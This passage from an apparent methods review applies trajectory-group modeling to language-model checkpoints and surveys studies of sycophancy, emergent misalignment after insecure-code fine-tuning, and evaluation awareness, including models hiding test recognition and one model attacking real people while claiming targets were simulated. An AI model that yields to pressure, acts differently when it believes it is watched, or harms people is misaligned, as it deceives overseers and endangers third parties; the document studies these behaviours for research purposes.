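Average capitulation can stay level while the model yields on different questions. Huang and Cai therefore made an item map for each checkpoint, which records how much pressure changes the log-odds of a flip on each story. They then predicted the released model's map from earlier checkpoints. Some verdicts fall easily even without pressure, so they first made a prediction from the earlier checkpoint's unpressured answers alone, then added its map. The gain is

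I = 1 − SSE(answers + map) / SSE(answers),

where SSE is the sum of squared errors on held-out stories. It is 1 if the map removes all the remaining error and 0 if it adds nothing.

Across 29 lineages, the median gain from the base model's map was .03. For OLMo-3 7B Instruct, the gain, pooled over 13 kinds of pressure, was .53 from the supervised fine-tuning checkpoint and .92 from the DPO checkpoint. Models with the same base but different post-training are poor predictors of each other. Hermes-3 and Meta's assistant share a Llama base, but in the peanut story, an opposing opinion raised the flip probability from .12 to .94 in Hermes-3 and only from .49 to .60 in Meta's assistant.

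The likely reason is that the map rarely becomes stable enough during pretraining to carry into post-training. Neighboring pretraining checkpoints of OLMo, Apertus and SmolLM3 predicted each other's maps with a median gain of only .01 to .13, while neighboring checkpoints in OLMo and Tülu-3 post-training reached .65 to .99. Post-training data consist largely of conversations, so they directly affect how the model answers pushback, and different conversations leave different weak spots. K2-Horizon 3.7B does not fully fit this explanation, because its map was fairly stable in mid-training (.60) but still predicted little of the final one.

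Pretraining does leave some trace in the final map. At some pretraining checkpoints, the unpressured answers alone explained 30% to 45% of that map. Five OLMo-3 models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, and the base model's map gave gains of .33 to .94 for them. This suggests that supervised fine-tuning and DPO cause most of the change in the map, although those five models may simply have changed less overall.

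Two lineages with the same average curve can therefore have different weaknesses. Huang and Cai tried to identify the 20% of stories on which Tülu-3 70B yielded most. A list from its own DPO checkpoint was 90% correct, and a list from another model with the same base was 50% correct. Random choice would be 20% correct. An auditor could not work out which questions to ask from a lineage's trajectory group alone.

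Clustering individual stories doesn't fully solve this, because a group-based trajectory model gives each story one group for its whole history, and post-training reorders the stories. It would be better to group the stories separately for pretraining and post-training, then use Nagin's joint model to estimate how a story's group in one phase relates to its group in the other.

### Studies that disagree about the stage

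In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three model families on three sycophancy benchmarks. In SycEval, users argue against correct answers to mathematical and medical questions. In the Perez benchmark, users describe their beliefs and then ask for the model's view. In ELEPHANT, users ask for advice, and replies count as sycophantic if they validate the user, avoid direct guidance or accept a doubtful premise. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses.

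| Benchmark | Model | Base | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimization | Final |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
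| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that preference optimization is not the main source of sycophancy, because the score after supervised fine-tuning was always at least 92% of the score after preference optimization. This ratio understates the effect of preference optimization because both scores include the sycophancy already present in the base model. On the Perez benchmark, Tülu 3's score rose by 19.9 points from the base model to the end of preference optimization, and 7.2 of those points, more than a third, came from preference optimization.

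From base to supervised fine-tuning, sycophancy fell in all three models on SycEval and rose in all three on the other two benchmarks. Clustering would therefore put sycophancy in a declining or a rising group depending on the benchmark. SmolLM3's SycEval score fell to 24.5% in mid-training, then more than doubled at supervised fine-tuning but was still below the base score. Comparing only the base and fine-tuned models would show a small net decline and miss both changes.

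*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the sycophancy rate of OLMo-3 7B Instruct more than doubled at the direct preference optimization (DPO) stage, whereas Yang and colleagues' three scores for the 7B model rose by 2.2 to 4.0 points. These results may not conflict, because a low rate can double by rising a few points and the tests were different.

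Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, explain part of the disagreement. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 checkpoints from five lineages, with and without a claim that a particular answer was right. The gap is the model's initial preference for its own answer over the suggested one, in log-odds. The push is how much of that gap the claim removes. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if

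push ≥ gap.

A decline in switching after fine-tuning may mean only that the model has become more confident in its answers. Suppose a base model prefers its answer to the alternative by a gap of 1, and a claim pushes it toward the alternative by 1.5, so it switches. After fine-tuning, the gap is 3 and the push is 2, so the model keeps its answer even though the claim now influences it more. Clustering the gap and the push separately would show which of them changed.

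Yao and colleagues found that every base model deferred to claims in the prompt. Base models largely kept their answers when a user objected without naming an alternative, while every post-trained model gave in more often than its base. This seems to contradict Huang and Cai, who found capitulation before post-training in most lineages, but their main score uses opinions that name a verdict, and they plant verdicts that the model may never have held. On bare challenges, OLMo-3 7B scored about zero until 2,000 steps into mid-training, which is closer to Yao and colleagues' result.

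### Misconduct that spreads from narrow fine-tuning

Emergent misalignment is harmful behavior across many contexts that follows fine-tuning on a narrow task. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025 after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then gave responses in unrelated conversations that expressed a willingness to harm people. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and tested 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned these 12 with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

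Each model then completed 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", three times each. Another model rated the completions from 0 to 10, with 10 meaning fully aligned. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as misaligned if it scored significantly lower after training on insecure code than after the same training on secure code.

Two of the 12 models were misaligned on both seeds (consistent), three on only one (inconsistent) and six on neither (unaffected). The last model had results for only one seed and showed no effect. These categories depend heavily on the significance cutoff. Qwen3-235B counts as consistent, with drops of 1.02 and 1.21 points, while Llama-3.1-70B counts as inconsistent, with drops of 0.99 (p = .051) and 2.06, although its average drop was larger. With only two seeds, the categories also depend on chance. A model that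 became misaligned in exactly half of all runs would count as consistent a quarter of the time, inconsistent half the time and unaffected a quarter of the time.

Schreiber and Goldstein dated the onset of misalignment by looking for the last checkpoint with no significant difference from the secure-code version. By that point, the models had learned 93% of the coding task on average, and at least 90% in five of the seven affected runs. Misalignment therefore usually came after most of the task learning, but it didn't always come late in training. DeepSeek-V3.1's last such checkpoint was at step 8 of 40.

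According to the text, the researchers saved a checkpoint every five steps, but the seven safe steps are 8, 8, 36, 24, 12, 32 and 28, which are all multiples of four, not five. The tables for other tests also list step 31 and single steps from 1 to 4. The usual spacing was probably four steps, with some extra checkpoints early on. The discrepancy hardly affects the main result, but it matters to anyone treating the onsets as interval-censored.

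A bigger problem is the use of statistical significance to decide when a decline begins. A small decline counts as safe until it is large enough to detect, so a behavior that worsened steadily from the first step would still seem to have a late onset. In one DeepSeek-V3.1 run, though, the plotted difference stays near zero until step 8 and then grows sharply, which is better evidence of a delay.

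The timing also depends on the training data. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned. Eleven had a safe checkpoint, but none had one after step 4. That advice overlaps with the test's questions about safety and harm, so the misalignment is partly what the models were trained to do rather than a side effect.

Most models that declined on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, learned the coding task first and became less truthful later. In two runs, truthfulness fell before the model had learned much of the task. The researchers suggest that these two patterns are ends of a spectrum. In their tables, both exceptional models, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base and Llama-3.1-70B, followed the usual pattern on their other seed, so the pattern isn't a fixed property of a model.

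### Gradual or abrupt misalignment

Two 2025 reports described the change as a phase transition. Turner and colleagues saw a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behavior in models with a minimal LoRA adapter. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Arnold and Lörch divided the change in behavior into phases and found that alignment accounted for only about 3% of the change and degraded last.

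Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, looked for the transition again. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on sound advice, then on risky advice again. Following Turner and colleagues, they measured how sharply the adapter's weights v changed direction at step t:

cos(vₜ₋₅ − vₜ, vₜ₊₅ − vₜ).

The measure is −1 when the weights move in a straight line and +1 when they turn straight back. It spiked near step 200 of the first phase, but the rate of misaligned answers did not change at the same time. In later phases, it had many peaks and troughs whether the model was getting better or worse.

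The recovery was partly an artifact of answer length. At first, 40 examples of sound advice seemed to realign the model, which then stayed aligned despite further examples of risky advice. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, risky advice could misalign the model again. They studied one model and mainly one dataset, so sharp transitions may still occur elsewhere, but this signature doesn't reliably detect them.

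Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found a more gradual change in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. Across most of their combinations of model and data, misalignment rose logarithmically as training loss fell. They also varied the learning-rate schedule and found no run that learned the task equally well with much better alignment.

This is hard to reconcile with the delay Schreiber and Goldstein saw, but their main results are for code, while Zhang and colleagues' schedule experiments used financial advice. Loss can also fall very quickly at first, so a behavior that changes smoothly with loss may look abrupt when plotted against training steps. Since Wen and colleagues found that the outcome also varies with the pretraining checkpoint, it would be premature to assign emergent misalignment to a "sudden" group.

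### Modeling a stage boundary

Each training stage needs its own curve segment, because a single smooth curve would spread a change at the boundary over both stages. If a new stage starts at B, the expected score for a case in group j is

logit pᵢₜ = fⱼ(t) up to B

logit pᵢₜ = fⱼ(B) + aⱼ + gⱼ(t − B) after B, with gⱼ(0) = 0.

Here fⱼ is the curve in the earlier stage, aⱼ is an immediate shift in level, and gⱼ is any further change. A behavior that drops at once and then stays constant has a negative aⱼ and a flat gⱼ, while one that declines slowly has an aⱼ near zero and a falling gⱼ.

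The data often can't distinguish an immediate shift at the start of a training stage from a steep rise soon after. OLMo-3 7B's capitulation to stated opinions had already jumped by the first measured checkpoint in mid-training, 2,000 steps in, so either is possible. Its capitulation to bare challenges rose after that checkpoint, so modeling that rise requires a change point inside the stage. If developers release only one checkpoint from a stage, researchers can estimate the total change but not its shape.

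Extra segments add many parameters to a group model. With three groups and three boundaries, one shift and one slope per boundary in each group add 18. For 200 independent trajectories, the log-likelihood would have to improve by about 48 for BIC to favor the larger model. Fixing the slopes at zero where a stage has only one checkpoint would reduce the number of added parameters.

OLMo-3 Instruct starts from the Think model's supervised fine-tuning checkpoint, so the two models share all their training up to that point. Treating them as separate cases from the start would count this shared history twice. A researcher could instead fit the shared history once, then fit separate curves after the split.

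Even a well-fitted shift doesn't show that the new data caused it, so a comparison run is needed. Both runs start from the same checkpoint, and the effect at a later step is the difference between their scores:

effect(t) = Y_fine-tuned(t) − Y_comparison(t).

Schreiber and Goldstein's GPT-4o results, in percent, show how much the choice of comparison matters.

| Test | Original model | After secure code | After insecure code |
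| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment benchmark | 91.8 | 90.4 | 77.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 75.5 | 83.0 | 63.5 |

Training on insecure code left truthfulness 12 points below the original model and 19.5 points below the model trained on secure code, which had scored higher than the original. Zhang and colleagues found broad misalignment even after fine-tuning on the most upvoted answers to chemistry questions, though the most downvoted answers caused more.

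A comparison run can also show that a pattern is false. In Schreiber and Goldstein's study, models that began better aligned lost more alignment when trained on insecure code (r = −.60). But initial alignment did not predict the difference between the versions trained on insecure and secure code (r = −.15, p = .50). A group of "steep decliners" could therefore consist of models that are sensitive to any fine-tuning.

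The right comparison depends on the question. Training on secure code is a good comparison for learning what insecure examples add to ordinary code training. For learning what the whole stage does, the comparison is to continue the earlier stage's training for the same number of steps. The DPO study of OLMo-3 7B compared parts of a stage by running DPO twice more from the same supervised fine-tuning checkpoint, each time on a different subset of the data. One subset produced less than half the rise in sycophancy that the full dataset did, while the other produced a larger rise than the full dataset.

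### Lost or no longer expressed

When a score declines after fine-tuning, the model may have lost the ability or may have stopped using it. Both cases can produce identical curves, but they call for different remedies, since a different prompt may recover an unused ability.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) examined what a model represents separately from what it writes, using multi-digit addition and the post-training checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B Instruct. Probes, simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activity, detected carried digits about as well after supervised fine-tuning as after reinforcement learning. The written reasoning did change, and reasoning from the reinforcement learning checkpoint led to higher accuracy than reasoning from the earlier ones, whichever checkpoint was given it.

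This concerns an improvement, but the same tests would help with a decline. If probes still detect the information and the model succeeds when given good reasoning, the ability is probably not lost. A probe alone isn't enough, because it can detect information that the model doesn't use. Dalton found that manipulating the carry information inside the network did not reliably control the answers.

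Researchers can try to elicit misconduct with hostile instructions. Schreiber and Goldstein did this with models whose training they had stopped before misalignment appeared. Told to be "evil", the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, compared with 36% for the secure-code version and 74% for the fully trained one. This suggests that most of the misalignment had not yet formed. On three hostile prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time, close to the fully trained model's 52% to 53% and far above the secure-code version's 21% to 27%. Qwen's misalignment seems to have already formed without showing up in the ordinary test. A model can thus acquire a tendency well before it appears in default behavior.

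Relearning is another test, because if the ability survives in some form, a little training should restore it faster than a similar model could learn it for the first time. The quick recovery that Rao and colleagues first saw depended on answer length, so the retraining examples should match the original ones in style and length.

A decline in safe behavior may also be a partial return to the base model. Zhang and colleagues compared question-by-question scores for misaligned models and their pretrained versions and found average correlations of about .3. The scores are somewhat similar, but a correlation of that size would explain only about 9% of the variation, so most of the pattern must have another source.

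Researchers could cluster each behavior using two trajectories, its score under ordinary prompts and the highest score they can elicit. If only the first falls, the behavior belongs with those the model can still produce but no longer expresses under ordinary prompts. Clustering on the first trajectory alone would mix these behaviors with those whose highest elicited score also falls.

### When models recognize a test

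Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, can change between checkpoints and so break measurement invariance. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Bharadwaj and Kirk on how often OLMo-3's outputs mention that it may be in a test. These mentions were negligible in pretraining, increased substantially at supervised fine-tuning, fell at DPO and rose again with reinforcement learning. If awareness affects how the model behaves, the measured rates of its other behaviors could rise and fall between the same training stages even if its behavior with real users stayed the same.

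Suppose a model misbehaves 20% of the time when it thinks a situation is real and 5% of the time when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes a proportion q of tests, its measured rate is

.05q + .20(1 − q).

When q rises from .1 to .8, the measured rate falls from 18.5% to 8%. Clustering would group this behavior with those that training reduced, even though the model still behaves the same way in situations it takes to be real.

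Leaving out responses that mention testing won't solve this. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a think tank analysis, reports results from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) that Anthropic included in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6. That model correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A curve based on what the models said would show awareness falling even though they had become better at recognizing tests.

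It may also become harder to learn about awareness from what models write. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable appear to be weakening in the institute's pre-release tests. The institute tested different models, not checkpoints of one lineage, but a laboratory testing its own checkpoints would face the same problem.

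*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes mixed evidence on whether evaluation awareness makes models look better. One study it cites found that when models said they were being evaluated, this had little causal effect on their benchmark behavior, while another found that it raised refusal rates in Kimi K2.5.

Suspecting a test may also make a model behave worse. In a July 2026 security test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat misconduct as important evidence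 even when the model suspects a simulation.

So researchers have no standard correction to apply to every curve. They can partly address the problem by measuring recognition separately at each checkpoint, asking the model whether a transcript comes from a test, and by repeating the behavioral test with more and less realistic versions of the same situation. If misconduct falls after reinforcement learning only in the obvious tests, its curve should not go into a declining group.

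## Spurious groups: the objections from developmental science and how to test for them

A trajectory-group method will usually return groups whether or not distinct kinds of cases exist, and good fit statistics don't establish whether they do. Developmental scientists have argued about this since the early 2000s. Their objections also apply to training curves, but some of the disputes are easier to settle for models than for people because developers can repeat a training run and change one thing in it.

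### Facts or useful fictions

The most debated objection is that researchers come to treat groups as real things. Sampson and Laub (2005), in *Seductions of Method*, point out that a group-based trajectory model (GBTM) assumes that groups exist, and "a model cannot be said to discover what it assumes". They don't deny that chronic offenders exist, but they doubt that the causes of chronic offending differ in kind from those of other offending, that offenders come in exactly two kinds, and that anyone can predict who will become a career criminal.

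Sampson and Laub also object to the idea of development they see behind the groups. Nagin and Tremblay had compared their method to cinema, because a photograph of a person at one age can't show where that person is "destined to go". Sampson and Laub answer that we can say someone was on a path only after the path is complete, and that having followed it doesn't show the person was bound to.

Nagin and Tremblay reply that critics mistake a summary for a claim about nature. They say that the number of groups in a sample isn't fixed and that members don't follow their group's curve exactly. They had written in 2001 that the groups are "an approximation of an underlying continuous process". They compare this approximation to answering "Did you have a good day?" with a yes. Few days are good throughout, but both people understand the answer as a quick summary. The example doesn't persuade Sampson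 and Laub, because people often say "fine" when they feel terrible, and then the category is false.

Sampson and Laub also apply Nagin and Tremblay's reply to Moffitt's theory that there are two kinds of offender. If nobody belongs to a group, her theory explains something that doesn't exist. If the number of groups isn't fixed, there could just as well be ten kinds of offender. If members needn't follow their group's curve, life-course-persistent offenders may stop offending. Sampson and Laub conclude that Nagin and Tremblay are inconsistent, because the two had earlier recommended the method for asking whether certain types of people have distinctive trajectories.

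Brame, Paternoster and Piquero (2012), in *Thoughts on the Analysis of Group-Based Developmental Trajectories in Criminology*, defend a middle position. They value the groups as descriptions and think researchers can also use them to test the predictions of theories, including theories that don't divide offenders into types.

The reply is coherent, but if the groups only approximate a continuous range, a developer can't infer that two behaviors in one group share a cause.

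### How well groups approximate a continuum

*Factors Affecting the Adequacy and Preferability of Semiparametric Groups-Based Approximations* (Sterba, Baldasaro and Bauer, 2012) used simulations to test the separate question of whether groups are a good approximation. Earlier tests had been favorable, but they used at least 500 cases that differed in only one or two ways, such as level and slope. Sterba and colleagues surveyed 100 published psychology studies and found that 48 had fewer than 500 cases.

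They simulated people measured seven times whose trajectories varied continuously. With 1,000 people, numerical scores and normally distributed variation, the model with the best Bayesian information criterion (BIC) had five groups when people differed only in level, eight when they also differed in slope, and nine when they differed in level, slope and curvature. When the distribution of levels had two peaks, the model with the best BIC still had four groups instead of two.

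The fitted curves also looked more distinct as people differed in more ways. When people differed only in level, the groups' curves were stacked one above another. When slopes also varied, the curves could cross, and when curvature varied too, they looked like different kinds of development. The crossing curves came from a continuum, though readers tend to take crossing as a sign of real groups.

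The groups were a good approximation only in the simplest case. The table shows the average error in the estimated variances of level, slope and curvature, as a percentage of the true values.

| How people differ | Groups, numerical scores | Groups, pass-or-fail scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Level | 2% | 22% |
| Level and slope | 15% | 42% |
| Level, slope and curvature | 32% | 60% |

For numerical scores, a continuous model that assumes normal variation had an average error of under 1%, even when the variation wasn't normal. But with pass-or-fail scores and skewed levels, it overestimated the variance of the levels by 60% to 80%, which was usually worse than the error from a model with groups.

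Training curves differ at least in onset, steepness and final level, so they are closer to the bottom row than the top. A handful of groups will probably understate how much behaviors vary, especially in less obvious ways. In Sterba and colleagues' simulation, with 250 people and normally distributed variation, the groups captured only about a quarter of the variance in curvature.

### Comparing models on held-out curves

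The test suggested earlier for PolyPythias, which fits a group model and a shared-curve model to some runs and compares their predictions for the rest, can show whether groups add anything to continuous variation. The score for each model is the log-probability that it gives to the held-out curves:

score = Σᵢ log P(Yᵢ | parameters estimated from the other runs).

The model with the higher held-out score is the better choice. Nielsen, Rosenthal and colleagues (2014), in *Group-based Criminal Trajectory Analysis Using Cross-validation Criteria*, recommend using held-out data to choose the number of groups in criminology too, partly because common programs don't always find the best-fitting model and so report the wrong BIC.

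The researcher has to hold out whole runs. If curves from one run appear in both the fitting data and the test data, a dip that affected the entire run will help the model predict the test curves. To test whether new behaviors will fall into the same groups, the researcher also has to leave some behaviors out of the fitting data entirely.

With ten runs, one can hold out each in turn and calculate the ten differences in score. Suppose the group model scores 12 points higher per run on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 20. The standard error is then 20/√10, or about 6.3, so the advantage is suggestive but not conclusive. Even that standard error is only approximate, because the fits share most of their data.

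The shared-curve model should allow skewed or flat variation between cases, not only normal variation. In *State dependence and trajectory models*, Wheeler simulated counts for 200 cases that differed continuously in level, and a model with normal variation beat every group model by a wide margin on BIC. But the simulated variation was itself normal. If onsets in training are heavily skewed, a group model may beat a normal one only because several groups can fit a skewed distribution better than one bell curve can.

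The researcher can use the same data to answer Sampson and Laub's question about prediction. Using only the first half of each held-out curve, the researcher calculates the probability that the curve belongs to each group, then forecasts the second half. If a continuous model forecasts it equally well, knowing the group is of no practical use in the middle of a run.

### Groups in data that contain none

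The second objection is that the methods find groups in data that have none. Skardhamar (2010), in *Distinguishing Facts and Artifacts in Group-Based Modeling*, simulated offending histories without meaningful groups, analyzed them as criminologists usually do, and recovered groups that seemed distinct. Skardhamar concludes that the method, as generally applied, can't provide evidence for or against types of offender. The problem is partly how researchers use the method, because theories without types can predict the same results and few studies test those theories as alternatives.

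Mésidor, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Does group-based trajectory modeling estimate spurious trajectories?*, simulated six situations, most with 500 people measured five times. They used BIC to choose the number of groups, then repeated the analysis with a model that allows people in the same group to differ in level.

| Simulated data | True groups | GBTM | Lowest average posterior | Relative entropy | With variation in level |
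| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clearly separate groups | 3 | 3 | .98 | .98 | 3 |
| One group with a much wider range | 3 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | No solution |
| Groups that overlap at some ages | 3 | 3, wrong shapes | .56 | .34 | 3 |
| Growing variation within groups | 3 | 6 | .86 | .87 | 4 |
| A uniform continuum | 0 | 3 | .83 | .65 | None |
| No pattern over time | 0 | 4 | .84 | .66 | None |

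The average posterior, which measures how confidently the model assigns cases, passed the usual minimum of .7 in every group in both ungrouped datasets. Relative entropy fell below .8 in both, which is a warning sign. But neither measure revealed the error when the analysis produced two or six groups instead of three. Mésidor and colleagues simulated each situation only once, so the table shows what can go wrong but not how often.

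They also analyzed real surveys in which 169 Montreal students reported how often they had trouble sleeping. The model found three groups with mostly flat curves, although individual students' sleep often changed sharply from one survey to the next. The changes came at different times for different students, so they canceled out in the group averages. Behaviors that collapse at different checkpoints, as several did in the Olmo 3 models, could end up in a "stable" group for the same reason. Plotting the individual curves would reveal the problem.

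False groups can also arise when a score depends on its own previous value. Wheeler simulated 1,500 people with pass-or-fail results at 15 points. Each person's underlying tendency drifted at random, with a correlation of .9 from one point to the next. When set to find five groups, the program returned one that stayed high, one that stayed low, one that rose, one that fell and one that rose and then fell. The average posterior probability of membership was above .7 in four of the five.

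This is worrying for checkpoints because each one starts from the weights of the one before, so a behavior that merely drifts could show a long rise or fall. But Wheeler fixed the number of groups at five to match another study, so the simulation doesn't show that BIC would have chosen five.

### A worked case without groups

A simple calculation shows why a GBTM divides a continuum. Suppose 100 cases have flat true curves, with levels spread evenly over a range and a variance of 1. Each case is tested at T checkpoints, and each score includes random noise with a variance of .25.

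With one group, the model has to treat all the differences between cases as noise, so it estimates a noise variance of 1 + .25 = 1.25. If it instead cuts the range into K equal slices and treats each as a group, the variance of the levels inside a slice is only 1/K², and the estimated noise falls to 1/K² + .25. The approximate gain in log-likelihood over one group is

(100T/2) ln[1.25 / (1/K² + .25)] − 100 ln K.

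The first term is the benefit of smaller noise, which grows with the number of checkpoints. The second is the reduction from not knowing in advance which group a case is in, which does not depend on the number of checkpoints. BIC then subtracts ln 100, or about 4.6 points of log-likelihood, for each added group, because each group adds two parameters, its level and its share. The table gives the gain after this penalty.

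| Number of groups | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 checkpoints | 0 | 155 | 191 | 194 | 186 | 174 | 161 | 147 |
| 20 checkpoints | 0 | 842 | 1,123 | 1,234 | 1,282 | 1,302 | 1,309 | 1,309 |

In data with no groups, BIC selects four groups with 5 checkpoints and seven with 20, where eight is almost tied. With 60 checkpoints it would select about 12.

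The usual measures of classification would not help detect spurious groups. On the same approximation, the average posterior is about .9 and relative entropy about .85 with 5 checkpoints. With 20, the average posterior is slightly higher and relative entropy is about .92. Both entropy values are above the .8 used to flag the continuum in Mésidor and colleagues' study.

A researcher can check whether the number of groups grows with the number of checkpoints by fitting the model to every fourth checkpoint, then every second, then all of them. If the cases really had four exact levels, BIC would choose four groups each time, because a fifth would add almost nothing to the fit. If the number keeps rising, the model is probably using extra groups to approximate variation that it has no other way to represent. That variation could still lie within a few real groups, which is the situation a growth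 mixture model (GMM) is meant for.

### What a growth mixture model repairs

A GMM can describe the 100 flat curves with one group whose members vary in level. This adds one parameter, the variance of the levels, and raises the log-likelihood by about 250 points with 5 checkpoints and 1,390 with 20. Before its penalty, the four-group GBTM gained 208 with 5 checkpoints, and the seven-group one gained 1,336 with 20. The single-group GMM fits better in both cases, even though it assumes the levels are normally distributed and they are actually uniform.

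That false assumption still causes trouble, because two overlapping bell curves fit a flat distribution better than one does. With 20 checkpoints, the second curve would improve the fit by about 7 points against a penalty of 4.6, so BIC would narrowly select two groups. With 200 cases the margin would be wider, since the gain doubles to about 14 while the penalty rises only to 5.3. The GMM has reduced seven false groups to two, which is a big improvement but doesn't solve the problem.

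In 2003, Daniel Bauer and Patrick Curran showed that a GMM can report several groups in a single population whose scores aren't normally distributed. Suppose most skills improve a little over some stretch of training and a few improve a lot. One bell curve can't fit the long tail, but a tall narrow curve and a low wide one together can, and a researcher may then label the two groups "ordinary" and "fast" learners. *Extracting Spurious Latent Classes in Growth Mixture Modeling With Nonnormal Errors* traces part of the problem to researchers using the same models and fit statistics both to find subgroups and to fit oddly shaped distributions.

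Checkpoint scores often pile up near 0 or 1, so the earlier advice to fit the groups to two different scores applies here. A group that appears when using accuracy but not log-odds probably came from the shape of the scores' distribution.

In Mésidor and colleagues' simulations, the flexible model produced no solution for one dataset and four groups instead of three for another, in which variation within groups grew over time. They recommend fitting more than one kind of model and don't think a researcher can know beforehand which one is right.

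### Simulating ungrouped curves

Because no fit statistic is reliable here, the best check is to find out what the whole procedure does with data that have no groups but otherwise resemble the real ones. The bootstrap test described earlier simulates data from a model with one group fewer, so it can show that four groups fit better than three without ever asking whether there are any. A test for spurious groups has to simulate from a continuous model instead:

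1. Fit one shared curve to all the cases, with each case free to shift it in time, stretch it and change its height.
2. Look at how the shifts, stretches and heights are distributed. Smooth each distribution just enough to leave a single peak, without forcing it to be normal.
3. Draw new cases from the smoothed distributions, keeping the correlations between onset, steepness and height. Add the same noise as in the real tests, the same checkpoints and any disturbances that affect a whole run.
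4. Apply the full procedure to the simulated data, including the choice of the number of groups. Repeat this a few hundred times.

The researcher then compares the real result with the simulated ones on a measure chosen beforehand, such as how much better four groups predict held-out curves than the shared curve does. If 7 of 199 simulated datasets score at least as high as the real data, the p-value is (7 + 1)/(199 + 1) = .04. If ungrouped data yield four groups nine times out of ten, finding four groups in the real data is very weak evidence that the groups exist.

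Step 3 is easy to get wrong. If the simulation leaves out the disturbances that a run's curves share, this test will be biased, as the bootstrap test is. If the measured curves drift between checkpoints, as the curves in Wheeler's simulation do, the simulated curves need to drift too.

Simulating data that do have groups is also useful, because if a method can't recover groups of the size and separation a researcher expects, its failure to find any in the real data isn't informative. When Wheeler simulated 200 cases from three true groups, the method misplaced only four cases, although BIC barely distinguished three groups from four.

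### Results that depend on the window

The third objection concerns stability. In 2004, Elaine Eggleston, John Laub and Robert Sampson compared the groups they got from the criminal records of one set of men when they followed them for 18, 25, 38 and 63 years, and found that the results were sensitive to the length of follow-up. Nagin published a comment, and Doherty, Sampson and Laub (2004), in *On the Robustness and Validity of Groups*, replied with a warning against treating offender groups as distinct in research or policy. (Doherty had written the earlier paper under the name Eggleston.)

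According to Sampson and Laub, Nagin's comment described testing whether clusters have distinctive predictors as a central mission of the method. Researchers can still do this if the number of groups changes, as long as the predictors distinguish the new groups. Nagin and Tremblay later gave a more general answer, that the number of groups isn't immutable. It seems reasonable that 63 years of records should reveal differences that 18 years do not. But this answer makes the method hard to prove wrong, because any instability then counts as new information.

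The opposite and more troubling finding is that studies of drinking often report the same four groups, whose drinking stays low, stays high, increases or decreases. In *Alcohol use trajectories and the ubiquitous cat's cradle*, Sher, Jackson and Steinley (2011) used surveys of heavy drinking from 3,720 college students, taken eight times over four years. They varied the students' age at the start, the length of the period and the number of surveys, and the four shapes still tended to appear. The pattern is called a cat's cradle, after the string game, because the rising and falling curves cross between the two flat ones.

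If the groups are real courses of development, they should change with the time window we analyze. Somebody whose drinking increases in the first year and then stays high belongs in the increasing group if we start at the beginning and in the high group if we start a year later. If every window shows an increasing group, the shapes may come from the method. Wheeler's drifting scores produced the same four shapes plus a curved one, and they would do so in every window because the drift looks the same from any starting point. Mésidor and colleagues mention another cause, fitting curves that are too simple to follow the data.

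"Stable low", "stable high", "rising" and "falling" are also the obvious labels for behaviors in training. Readers should probably be suspicious of a paper that reports exactly those four groups, particularly if it covers only one stage.

### Refitting on shorter training and new seeds

For checkpoints, both tests of stability are simple to run. A researcher can refit the groups using only the first half or three quarters of training, and can fit them separately to runs with different seeds. The adjusted Rand index can then compare two fits:

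ARI = (S − E) / (M − E).

S is the number of pairs of cases that are together in both fits. If A pairs are together in one fit and B in the other, E = AB/[n(n − 1)/2] is the overlap expected by chance, and M = (A + B)/2 is the maximum. The groups' labels don't matter.

Suppose 20 behaviors fall into two groups of ten in one run and two groups of ten in another, with eight behaviors from each group staying together and two switching. Then S = 28 + 1 + 1 + 28 = 58, and A and B are both 90. There are 190 pairs, so E is 42.6 and M is 90. The index is

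(58 − 42.6) / (90 − 42.6) = .32.

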